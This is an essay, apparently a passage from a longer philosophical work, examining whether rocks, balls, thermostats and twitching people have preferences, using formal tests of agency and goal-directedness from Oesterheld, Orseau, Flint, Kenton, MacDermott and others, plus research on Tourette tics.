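One way to measure simplicity is by the length of a description in some fixed language. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, uses this to say which physical objects want what. Preference utilitarians think that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, and he wanted to state their view for a world that doesn't come with its agents already marked out. His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose values change step by step according to a fixed rule. A structure is any pattern of values in a finite group of cells. To find the probability that a structure has the utility function u, he applies Bayes' theorem:

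P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) P(u) / P(structure).

P(u) is the probability we give the function before looking at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler functions a higher probability. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick this structure from all possible ones. P(structure) is the same whatever u is, so we can ignore it when comparing two functions.

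If many structures serve a utility function equally well, the chooser could have picked any of them, so each gets only a small share of the probability. Oesterheld's example is entropy, a measure of disorder. Entropy increases nearly everywhere, so we don't conclude that a structure wants more of it just because it increases nearby. He expects a structure with no real aims to get a high probability only for constant utility functions, which give every outcome the same value.

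Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 possible structures and that each bit in a function's description halves its prior probability. The last column shows each function's prior multiplied by the probability of choosing one particular structure that fits.

| Utility function | Bits | Prior | Structures that fit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 1/2,000 |
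| Rest here | 10 | 1/1,024 | 500 | 1/512,000 |
| Keep the room at 20 degrees | 8 | 1/256 | 1 (the thermostat) | 1/256 |
| Be exactly this structure | 11 | 1/2,048 | 1 | 1/2,048 |

The behavior of a lump that lies still fits both "rest here" and the constant function, but the constant function is the better interpretation by 256 to 1 (512,000 ÷ 2,000). For the thermostat, "keep the room at 20 degrees" is better than the constant function by about 8 to 1, because someone who wanted a warm room would always choose the thermostat, while someone who didn't care would choose it once in a thousand times.

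The last row is less reassuring because we can tailor a utility function to any structure, however arbitrary, and in this example it roughly ties with the constant function. Singling out one structure in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which almost exactly cancels the thousandfold advantage of fitting only that one. The same would happen with a million structures, where singling one out would take about 20 bits. The result therefore depends on how many further bits it takes to express "be exactly". At 1 bit, as here, the lump is about as likely to want to be exactly what it is as to want nothing. At 5 bits, the constant function is about 16 times as likely. The number of bits depends on the language in which we write the descriptions, and no property of the lump determines which language we should use.

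Oesterheld acknowledges that the prior is ultimately subjective, that nobody could compute the formula in practice, and that P(structure | u) presupposes an agreed theory of rational choice, which philosophers don't have. He also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate his moral calculations.

The formula also cannot represent a structure without preferences. Oesterheld assumes that every structure has exactly one utility function, so a structure that wants nothing is treated as indifferent to everything. This does no harm in his ethics, since a constant function never favours one outcome over another, but it leaves open whether the structure has preferences at all. He briefly considers an alternative based on medical diagnosis, in which we would ask about each utility function separately. A structure could then have several utility functions or none, just as a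 patient can have several diseases or none.

### The goal of an imagined chooser

The formula gives the probability that someone who chose the structure had a certain goal, and Oesterheld treats that goal as the structure's own. He argues that a purely physical world contains only the structure itself, so its "true intentions" don't really exist. It is hard to say what the probability of such an intention would mean, whereas a choice is a process that could have produced the structure.

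But people often choose things whose goals differ from their own. A man who wants short grass might put a hungry sheep on his lawn. The sheep wants to eat, but short grass is a simple goal and few structures achieve it as well as a sheep does. The formula could therefore give a high probability to the sheep wanting short grass. The same problem arises with a hammer, which suits someone who wants to drive in nails but presumably wants nothing itself.

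Before introducing the formula, Oesterheld suggests putting an odd organism in different environments and seeing what it does to each. He could use this suggestion to answer the sheep example. If someone sets out tastier hay, the sheep will stop eating the grass. Someone who cared only about the grass, and didn't know what the surroundings would be like, would do better to choose a robot mower. Likewise, the blue-minimising robot stops suiting someone who wants less blue in the world once a hologram appears.

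Observing a very good robot mower in more varied environments doesn't help us decide whether it has preferences, because it would cut the grass wherever its owner put it. We have to say either that the mower wants short grass or that its owner does and the mower is only a tool. Interpretivists can accept the first description, but someone who thinks preferences are inner states will want to see how the mower works before agreeing.

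### Agents and devices

The lectern test requires comparing an explanation that uses goals with one that doesn't. Oesterheld compares goals only with each other. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the comparison that Dennett described. A device hypothesis specifies what the system does in each situation, and an agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts whatever actions would achieve it. The observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind of explanation, spread over many particular hypotheses. She then watches the system and calculates

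P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the behaviour and D is the average for the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their test, a device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. The scores below measure how surprising the whole path is under each kind of hypothesis. Lower is better, and a gap of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

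| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The random path gets a 0.92 probability of being a device, even though the device hypotheses explain it poorly. Giving each of the four directions a one in four chance at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either kind of explanation. The probability only compares the two kinds with each other, so it can be high even when both are poor.

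The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change goals. The device score was 64.5 and the score for agents with a single fixed goal was 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent. They also included no agents with the goal of staying close to walls, so the method never compared this goal with the rule about turning.

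Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to some of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws do directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". They also consider the part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that proposes moves and plays well without looking ahead. Describing this part as a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as trying to win is simple.

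Interpretivists and mentalists disagree about Block's enormous table of stored replies. If such a table played Go, saying that it wants to win would be far simpler than listing its entries, so the interpretivist method would count it as an agent, which mentalists consider a mistake.

A technical problem arises if the observer considers every device that a computer program could describe. One such program could compute the best actions for any goal. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding that program, which lengthens the description by a fixed amount, and this limits how much better the agent explanation can ever be. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But their scheme doesn't penalize agents for the computing time that planning takes, so everything might then look like an agent. To offset this, they propose doubling the penalty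 for each bit of an agent's goal. These fixes are sensible, but the observer has to choose them before she looks at any system.

### An interpretation for every system

A more recent result explains why so much depends on such choices. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which interpretations are consistent with a system's behaviour, without assigning them prior probabilities. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and attributes to it a belief about its environment, which may be entirely wrong, and a goal. The goal is an event that might occur at any step, and the system needn't be able to tell when it has happened. An interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would make the event more likely to happen at least once in the environment the system supposedly believes in.

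The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. It also proves that a system that never acts at random has an interpretation in which its behaviour is the only best option. The observer can say that the system believes any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. This belief plays the same role as Shah's utility function. No such interpretation exists for a system that acts at random, just as no utility function could make the robot's coin toss the only best choice.

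McGregor and colleagues call the result a "no-go theorem" of a sort, and a challenge for the method of Orseau and colleagues, because it means that optimal pursuit of some goal doesn't make a system's behaviour distinctive. The method can meet the challenge only by giving contrived interpretations a low prior probability or leaving them out, as happened with the balloons. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a contrived belief would ever be useful for explaining a real agent. But their framework can't yet rank interpretations, and they suspect that the solution will involve limits on what a system can remember or compute.

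They also show how closely the belief we attribute to a system depends on the goal we attribute to it. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, pressing A will bring a second success, and if it fails, pressing B will bring its first. It can't tell which has happened. Its goal is to succeed at least once, so it should press B. The observer can permissibly interpret this choice in two ways. She may say that the system is certain, without justification, that it failed, and wants to succeed from now on. Or she may say that it correctly believes it has probably succeeded already, and doesn't care about succeeding twice.

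An observer might rule out some interpretations by examining a system's internal states. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo propose checking whether those states change as beliefs should when new information arrives, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal. This test is stricter than matching outward behaviour. However, McGregor and colleagues report that in related work, limited to whether internal states could count as consistent beliefs, the conditions were fairly weak and the interpretations were not unique.

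### Can representation theorems pick out the right interpretation?

Some philosophers have hoped to avoid all these choices by using a stronger kind of theorem. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the probabilities of the lotteries are given, but Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. If a person's preferences among acts meet Savage's conditions, then exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of its zero and unit) represent her as maximising expected utility. These functions might therefore seem to be her beliefs and desires.

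Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a system need not have the beliefs and desires that a representation theorem assigns to it. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, by which they mean his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he keeps choosing what will protect her. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because the assignment depends only on his preferences.

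The claim that such a case is impossible is a claim about psychology and isn't part of the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if the claim is empirical, the evidence is against it. For example, many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Saying that people approximately maximise expected utility doesn't help much, because psychologists have rival theories that approximate our choices better. Saying that the theorem would describe our beliefs and desires if our preferences met its conditions doesn't help either, because nobody has studied people like that.

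The claim might instead be a definition, so that "utility" just means whatever function the theorem supplies. No experiment could then refute it. But most people would have no utilities, because their preferences violate the theorem's conditions. We would also have no reason to think that utility, defined this way, has anything to do with what people want.

This is a strong argument against reading beliefs and desires off choices alone, but it is weaker against Lewis, whose interpretation has to make sense of much more than choices. Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs are also connected with perception, memory, anger and fear. After the blow, Holmes would presumably be disappointed each time Adler escaped, and an interpreter could use that as evidence. Lewis can also accept a psychology that is only roughly true. But the experiments still matter to him, because if people don't weigh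 risks as decision theory describes, interpreting them as if they did may get their desires wrong.

Elliott argues that the theorems wouldn't help an interpreter even if people met the conditions perfectly. He accepts the proof that a rich enough preference ranking determines a person's beliefs and desires. But Lewis's interpreter starts with what Karl does, and what he would have done if his senses had given him different evidence, rather than with a ranking. She can't even list his options without knowing what he believes he can do.

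Suppose Karl prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup, and orders the curry. To find out how he ranks pasta and soup, the interpreter needs to know what he would order if he learned only that the curry had run out. But any real evidence of this would also tell him other things. He might see an empty pot or smell burning from the kitchen, and either could change what he thinks of the pasta.

A revealed-preference theorist would ask what Karl would choose if pasta and soup were his only options. Elliott rejects this too, because he thinks no plausible account of how people revise their beliefs lets us infer Karl's actual preferences from that choice. He points out that Karl could always do something else, such as dance like a chicken or sing a Springsteen ballad. For pasta and soup to be his only options, Karl would have to believe that something had made every other action impossible, and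 that belief might change what he wants, including whether he wants dinner.

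## Does a rock have preferences?

Karl can always do something else, even if it is only dancing like a chicken. A rock on a hillside can't, which is probably part of why people feel sure that it has no preferences. Carlsmith shares their judgement but gives no argument for it. We can build one from two premises:

1. A system prefers one alternative to another only if the difference between them could make a difference to what it does or how it evaluates things.
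2. No difference between alternatives could have either effect on a rock.

If both premises are true, a rock has no preferences.

Premise 1 includes evaluation to allow for the Weather Watchers, who care about rain but can't act. The premise is hard to deny. Suppose someone insisted that Ann prefers tea to coffee, but that nothing she did, thought or felt could ever depend on which she was going to get. We would have no idea what this preference consisted of.

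The premise concerns only strict preferences, so someone could accept the argument and still call the rock indifferent to everything. But if Ann is indifferent between two cups, a slight improvement to either one will lead her to choose it. No change to an alternative would count as an improvement for the rock, so calling it indifferent seems no more accurate than calling it undecided.

Premise 2 is false if we read it loosely. Rocks expand in sunlight, dissolve in acid and roll down slopes, so the difference between sun and shade affects what a rock does. But suppose a round rock sits on a track that slopes down to the left. Further along, the track might lead to a soft hollow, to a hammer that will smash the rock, or to a lift that will carry it back up. The rock rolls left in every case, because its direction depends on the slope under it and not on where the track leads.

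So premise 2 is true if it is about the outcomes themselves, before they happen. Premise 1 then has to be about them too, which adds a requirement: a system has preferences only if something in it anticipates outcomes or stands in for them, as Ann's belief about a cup does before she drinks. People who attribute preferences to rocks and balls can reject this requirement, and until someone defends it, the argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

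### Sitting still and rolling downhill

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that expected utility theory is about whether decisions are consistent, not how they are made. In that sense, the commenter says, a rock rationally pursues a preference for sitting still, because it never does anything inconsistent with that preference.

Anyone who holds this view must account for a rock that rolls ten metres when a hiker kicks it. If rolling counts as the rock's action, the rock acted against its preference. If rolling doesn't count because the hiker caused it, then sitting still shouldn't count either, because gravity and friction caused that. The commenter could say that the rock prefers to sit still except after a kick, but this is another utility function that someone wrote down after watching the behaviour, like Shah's.

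The rock's behaviour also gives us no reason to choose this preference over others. If we guess that Ann prefers coffee, we will change our minds after seeing her repeatedly choose tea. But nothing the rock does would correct a guess that it prefers to sit still, to be grey or to be near an oak tree. In an online discussion about extracting preferences from physical objects, one participant suggested that this is how rocks differ from people. Different starting guesses about a rock would lead to different final answers, while different guesses about a person might all lead to the same one. The suggestion is attractive but remains informal.

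The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) points out that if we look only at behaviour, every physical system has preferences, and any system in equilibrium seems to have satisfied them. niplav calls this nonsensical and sees a similar problem with people. Unless we assume that people are sometimes irrational, we could say that everyone is always perfectly fulfilling their preferences. A prisoner stays in a locked cell as reliably as the rock stays on its hillside, so we need evidence other than his location to say that he would rather leave.

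Another writer makes a more careful claim about a ball on a hill. A ball alone, being round, prefers to roll. A ball and gravity together prefer that the ball roll downhill, and only the ball, gravity and the hill together prefer that the ball be at the bottom. The writer means this literally and considers these preferences the same kind of thing as human ones.

On this view, the preference for the ball to be at the bottom belongs to a larger system, never to the ball itself. The same reasoning also attributes preferences to some odd systems. If Ann is standing on an icy slope, then Ann, gravity and the slope together prefer her to be at the bottom, whatever Ann herself prefers. So even if we accept the claim, we can't use it to work out what a rock or a ball prefers.

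The writer is also puzzled about how to separate the ball's preference for rolling downhill from its ability to do so, and suspects that they are almost the same thing. We could describe a ball resting against a wall as thwarted, but the force that supposedly makes it want to roll is the same force that would carry it down. A thermostat is different because turning its dial changes the temperature the system aims at without changing what the heater can do.

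### Preferences in degrees

Perhaps a rock has preferences only to a tiny degree. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), Brian Tomasik considers whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees Celsius prefers that temperature, and whether opening the windows violates its preference. He asks the same about gravity pulling on a ball and a knee that jerks when a hammer taps it. He suggests that by "preferences" we mean the desires of some kind of agent, especially a conscious one. But he doesn't think there is a sharp boundary between such agents and other systems, because we can see people and animals as very complicated thermostats.

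Tomasik might therefore give a thermostat's preference an extremely small moral weight. He would rather thwart the preferences of ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He notes that microscopic processes might then outweigh everything else, because they are far more numerous. He replies that a digital thermostat is much more complex than a chemical bond, and that complexity plausibly adds weight.

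This reply needs a very steep scale. A kilogram of quartz contains about 4 × 10²⁵ bonds between silicon and oxygen atoms, and a stretched bond pulls its atoms back together, much as a thermostat restores a temperature. For these bonds to matter less in total than ten million thermostats, each would have to count for less than

10⁷ ÷ (4 × 10²⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹

of a thermostat. It is unclear why a small computer and some buttons should make that much difference. Tomasik also allows that we could require a minimum level of complexity before a preference counts at all, which would avoid the problem by restoring a boundary.

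His scale measures how much a preference matters, not the degree to which a system has one. A mouse's preference for warmth might be definite and still matter less than a person's. Oesterheld's formula also applies to every physical structure, but it gives the probability of each utility function. For a lump of rock, the most likely should be a constant function, which ranks all outcomes equally. Anyone who thinks that having a preference is a matter of degree has to explain what a mouse has more of than a thermostat. Several writers on goals have proposed answers that we could check by observing a system.

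### Going round the wall

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared how objects and living things respond to obstacles. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon climbs over or finds another way. Bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, although going down a little way would free them. A frog in the same position explores until it finds the rim, then swims under it and comes up outside.

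The filings follow a fixed path, whether or not it reaches the magnet, while Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end. For James, the mark of a mind is that it pursues future ends and chooses the means to them. He thought we attribute no mind to sticks and stones because they seem to move only when something pushes them.

A stream is a harder case than a stone, because it flows round a boulder and continues to the sea. But it can do this only where the whole way round is downhill, whereas the frog goes down in order to get up. Moving temporarily away from an apparent goal is therefore better evidence of a goal than avoiding an obstacle is, though it isn't conclusive. A ball that is moving fast enough can roll over a ridge into a deeper valley, but it would have climbed the ridge even if there had been no valley.

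James also describes experiments in which a headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses its left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the frog was acting for a purpose, since the right trigger of a double-barrelled gun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James reports their reasoning without endorsing it, and notes that most people explain many other useful processes, such as digestion and the growth of plants, by automatic mechanisms. The frog might have a second reflex that starts when the irritation continues. So a system could pass James's test, which a rock fails, without evaluating anything.

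### The ball in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of goal-directedness that can be described without mentioning minds. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock, 2023) describes two of them. A system shows persistence if it returns to its course after something knocks it off, and plasticity if it finds that course from many starting points. A homing torpedo has both, because it heads for the ship from wherever it is launched and corrects its course if a current pushes it sideways.

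A ball in a bowl reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it still gets there if someone nudges it on the way. Nagel refused to call the ball goal-directed, because its behaviour follows directly from the laws of nature. He required a goal-directed system to have internal mechanisms that can act independently of one another, such as a torpedo's separate jets. The biologist Ernst Mayr similarly distinguished processes that an internal program controls, such as those that depend on DNA, from a rock falling down a well.

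The biologist Daniel McShea thinks the real difference is complexity. In his view, gravity directs the ball just as a chemical gradient directs a bacterium towards food, and the ball seems less purposeful only because we understand gravity so well. Babcock imagines the discovery of a law that predicts the movements of microbes almost perfectly. Microbes would then seem more mechanical, but they would look for food exactly as before. Even Nagel admitted that people might reasonably have called a pendulum goal-directed before Newton. Babcock concludes that the ball is barely goal-directed and a falling rock even less so, because the rock has almost no capacity to leave its path and return.

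He is right that having a goal shouldn't depend on how much physics an observer knows, which was also the problem with Dennett's lectern. But preferring an end takes more than being directed towards it. Suppose a bowl has two dips, one 5 centimetres lower than the other, with a ridge between them. If we release a ball gently, it will settle in whichever dip is nearer. If the ball preferred lower places, the existence of a lower dip should affect it somehow, but a ball in the upper dip would behave the same way if the lower one weren't there. Similarly, a bacterium that only follows the local gradient doesn't respond to richer food elsewhere.

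A rock on a flat beach has neither persistence nor plasticity. If someone pushes it a metre to the left, it stays there.

### Where a system ends up

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines goal-like behaviour in terms of optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to move from a large set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, though only weakly. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit if something knocks it into a new one.

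A rock on a beach doesn't qualify either. It tends to stay in one piece, but it stays in the same states it started in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The same is true of its position. If the rock can start at any of 1,000 places on a level beach and stays where it starts, both sets have 1,000 members. If the beach were a hollow and the rock rolled to the same place from all the others, the target set would have only one member.

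This result depends on which states we count. Suppose we heat the rock to any temperature between 20 and 100 degrees and leave it on a beach at 15 degrees. It always ends up at 15 degrees, even if we warm it again on the way. If we describe the rock by its temperature, it is an optimizing system. We could instead count arrangements of atoms, as Flint does when he considers the universe's tendency towards disorder. In nearly all arrangements with the same total energy, the rock is as warm as the beach, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. This would exclude the rock, but it would also exclude the ball in the valley. The ball comes to rest at the bottom by turning its energy into heat, and it is at the bottom in nearly all arrangements with that total energy.

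The essay *Defining optimization* accepts that most definitions of optimization will include simple systems that settle into one state, and calls these cases "boring optimization". That is reasonable for studying optimization, but it doesn't help us decide whether a boring optimizer has preferences.

Flint's idea of retargetability is more useful for that purpose. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would make it an equally good optimizer with a different target, which means its preferences are separate from its abilities. For example, we could make a robot move a vase to a different place by changing a few of its memory cells. The ball on the hill lacks this separation, because no such change would make it roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, since we would have to alter the genetic code in all of its cells to change the shape of its leaves.

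Flint doesn't say which part of an optimizing system has the goal, and thinks the question often has no answer. A man trying to make money would fail without his liver, but his liver isn't trying to make money. We need a different kind of test to attribute a preference to a rock rather than to the rock and the beach together.

### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition resembles the example of the track with a hammer at the end.

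Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four. Choosing right then gives it a chance of

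0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30,

and choosing left gives it 0.70. After enough trials, a mouse that wants the cheese should learn to set off away from it. Something that was merely drawn to cheese would continue to set off towards it.

Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as a designed plug would, but if the pipe had been wider, the rock would still have been the same size. They think the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify this rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

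A thermostat fails the test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn on the cooler when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent, and argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the processes that create them.

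The same reasoning applies to the rock if a plumber chose it to fit the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, she would have chosen a larger rock, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test. But the plumber is the one who wants to stop the water. Including the creation process helps us discover whose goal an object serves, but it doesn't show that the object has a goal of its own.

Another difficulty is that a system can adapt only to changes it has information about. We can tell a person that the consequences have changed, or let a mouse find out by trying repeatedly. With an unfamiliar system, we may not know how to provide that information, so its failure to adapt is weaker evidence. This problem doesn't arise for the rock, because we know that however many times water flows past it in a pipe, nothing in it records how well it blocked the flow and changes what it does next. This is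 good support for premise 2, based on what we know about the insides of rocks as well as their behaviour.

### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea that we can attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. They measure how much better our predictions become when we assume a goal than when we guess at random. For a single choice between n actions, the score is the average of

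log q(a) − log(1/n),

where a is the action the system takes and q(a) is the probability we gave it on the assumption that it has the goal. We make q(a) proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a), and choose the number β that gives the best predictions. A β of 0 means the system acts at random, and a larger β means it pursues the goal more reliably.

Suppose a mouse goes towards some cheese 80% of the time. We give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The best β is log 2, which makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is then

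0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½ = 0.19,

using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score therefore shows how strongly the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, and we need the sign of β to tell whether the mouse seems to want it or to avoid it.

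MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, so a rock scores 0 for wanting good weather. Its score for sitting still depends on how many actions we think it has. If we list only "stay", we predict that action with certainty whatever goal we assume, and the score is log 1 − log 1 = 0. If we list both "stay" and "roll", the rock always stays and scores log 2, or 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

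They warn that any system that doesn't act at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does, so they recommend choosing goals that concern something other than the system's own actions. This advice doesn't help with the rock, because a goal about the rock's position is still a goal about whether it stayed. Before calculating the score, an observer still has to decide whether the rock could have done anything else.

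The difficulty of the goal also matters. MacDermott and colleagues tested programs that cross a small grid while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best program's score for that goal fell, because reaching it was easier and so was weaker evidence of aiming at it. Similarly, if we suppose that a rock's goal is to be somewhere on a large hillside, finding it there is very weak evidence that it has that goal.

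### Four systems compared

The table shows the results of applying these tests to a rock on a flat beach, a ball rolling in a bowl, a thermostat connected to a heater, and a bacterium with a fixed tendency to swim towards food. Some of the results come from the tests' original sources, and the others follow from applying the tests as described there.

| Test | Rock | Ball | Thermostat | Bacterium |
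|---|---|---|---|---|
| James: finds another way round an obstacle | No | No | No, it has only one means | Perhaps, by changing direction at random |
| Nagel: persistence and plasticity | No | Yes, but it lacks independent mechanisms | Yes | Yes |
| Flint: moves from many states to few | No, judged by position | Yes, weakly | Yes, with its room | Yes, with its surroundings |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if consequences change | No | No | Only with its designers | Only with the evolution that produced it |
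| MacDermott and colleagues: a goal improves prediction | No, if it has one action | No, if it has one action | Yes, for room temperature | Yes, for being near food |

The rock, described in the most natural way, fails every test. The other three systems get mixed results because the tests measure different things. Nagel and Flint consider where a system goes and how reliably it gets there, and a ball can do well on both. Kenton and colleagues consider whether the system would act differently if its actions led somewhere else, which is much closer to the demanding version of premise 1.

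Even a system that passes several tests for preferences may have very little of a ranking. A simple thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on at both 19 and 15 degrees, so we have no reason to say that it prefers 19 to 15, although 19 is closer to its setting. At most, it distinguishes "too cold" from "warm enough". A bacterium that responds to small increases in food concentration distinguishes many more levels. If having preferences is a matter of degree, the number of alternatives a system distinguishes by its behavior is a better candidate for measuring that degree than complexity, since a complicated lump of rock may not distinguish any.

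### What would a rock choose?

Shah points out that if we define an AI system's preferences by what it would choose, we could apply the same definition to a rock. If we reply that a rock can't choose, we need an account of choosing that excludes rocks but still applies to the AI system, and Shah finds it unclear what that would be.

One response is to apply the definition to a rock. Suppose we put a round rock on a sloping board with a button at each end, and each button brings about a different history of the world. The rock rolls onto the lower button. If we swap the histories, it still rolls onto the lower button. Which button it presses doesn't depend on which history that button produces, so by the definition it has no preference between the two histories.

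A dog that didn't know what the buttons did would get the same result, even if it would much prefer one of the histories. A fair test would have to present the alternatives in a way the dog could understand, perhaps by letting it try each button and experience a little of what followed. We can't do this for the rock. But if that is our reason for treating the two differently, we are relying on an account of what it takes for a system to register an alternative, as Shah said we would have to.

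Kenton and colleagues' test could provide the account of choosing that Shah's challenge requires. A movement would be a choice if the system would have moved differently had it learned that the consequences were different. This isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that the system has preferences, and it separates the mouse from the rock. But Kenton and colleagues accept that most systems trained by reinforcement learning fail the test after training, because their policies no longer change. A robot that had learned to find its charger in any room would then make no choices. We could relax the test to include any system that adjusts to what its sensors detect, but that would include thermostats as well as the robot.

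## Does a person who twitches prefer to twitch?

Carlsmith does argue for his claim about the twitching man. He imagines that God takes the man to a realm "beyond the world" and offers him two buttons. Button A creates a world in which he twitches in exactly the way he does now. Button B creates a world in which he is sane and healthy. Carlsmith predicts that the man would not consistently press A. He would twitch until he happened to hit one of the buttons. We can set out the argument like this:

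1. If the man preferred the twitching world to the healthy one, he would consistently press A.
2. He would not consistently press A.
3. So he does not prefer the twitching world.

But the same reasoning works for the other button. If the man preferred to be healthy, he would consistently press B, and he wouldn't do that either. We would have to conclude that he doesn't prefer health to a lifetime of twitching, which is hard to believe. A completely paralysed woman would press neither button, yet nobody would infer that she doesn't mind being paralysed.

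Premise 1 wrongly assumes that the man's preferences control his arm. Suppose they control it on one press in five, and on the other four his twitches are equally likely to hit either button. If he prefers health, he will press B with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or about 60 times in 100 trials. Purely random twitching would produce 60 or more presses of B only about 3% of the time, so an observer could find out what he wants despite the twitches. But if his preferences never control his arm, he will press B about 50 times whether he wants health, dreads it or has no preferences.

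So the experiment shows that the man's movements don't express a preference for twitching, but it doesn't show that he lacks one or that he prefers anything else. We believe he would rather be healthy because we know what people are like, which is a respectable reason on Lewis's approach to abnormal individuals. He may be in the state that leads other people to look for a cure.

We can still describe the man as maximising utility if we assign a 1 to whichever button his arm actually hits. But this is a different utility function from the one that made him seem to prefer twitching. That function assigned high utility to a world full of his twitches, so he had to press A to maximise it. The new one assigns utility to the press itself, whatever world results.

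### Tics, urges and tremors

Tourette syndrome begins in childhood and causes repeated movements and sounds, such as blinking, jerking the head or clearing the throat. Unlike Carlsmith's man, people who have it can press buttons, hold down jobs and explain what they want. They plainly have preferences, and the only uncertainty is whether their tics express any of them.

James Leckman and colleagues surveyed 135 people with tic disorders for *Premonitory Urges in Tourette's Syndrome* (1993), and 93% reported an uncomfortable urge before a tic. Most felt some relief afterwards, and 92% described their tics as at least partly a voluntary response to the urge. These are self-reports, but they make a tic sound more like scratching an itch than like a knee-jerk reflex.

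Tics also respond to rewards. Douglas Woods and Michael Himle tested this with four children in *Creating Tic Suppression* (2004). The number of tics fell by about a tenth when they only asked the children not to tic, and by about three quarters when the children could also earn tokens for short periods without a tic. The sample was very small, but the difference was large.

*Behavior Therapy for Children With Tourette Disorder* (Piacentini and colleagues, 2010) is better evidence that tics can decrease outside a reward experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 126 people aged 9 to 17 to behavioural treatment or to supportive therapy with education about tics. Those in behavioural treatment learned to notice an urge to tic and respond with a movement that made the tic difficult to perform. After ten weeks, the average score for tic severity had fallen from 24.7 to 17.1 with behavioural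 treatment and from 24.6 to 21.1 with supportive therapy. Assessors judged that 52.5% of the behavioural treatment group had clearly improved, compared with 18.5% of the supportive therapy group.

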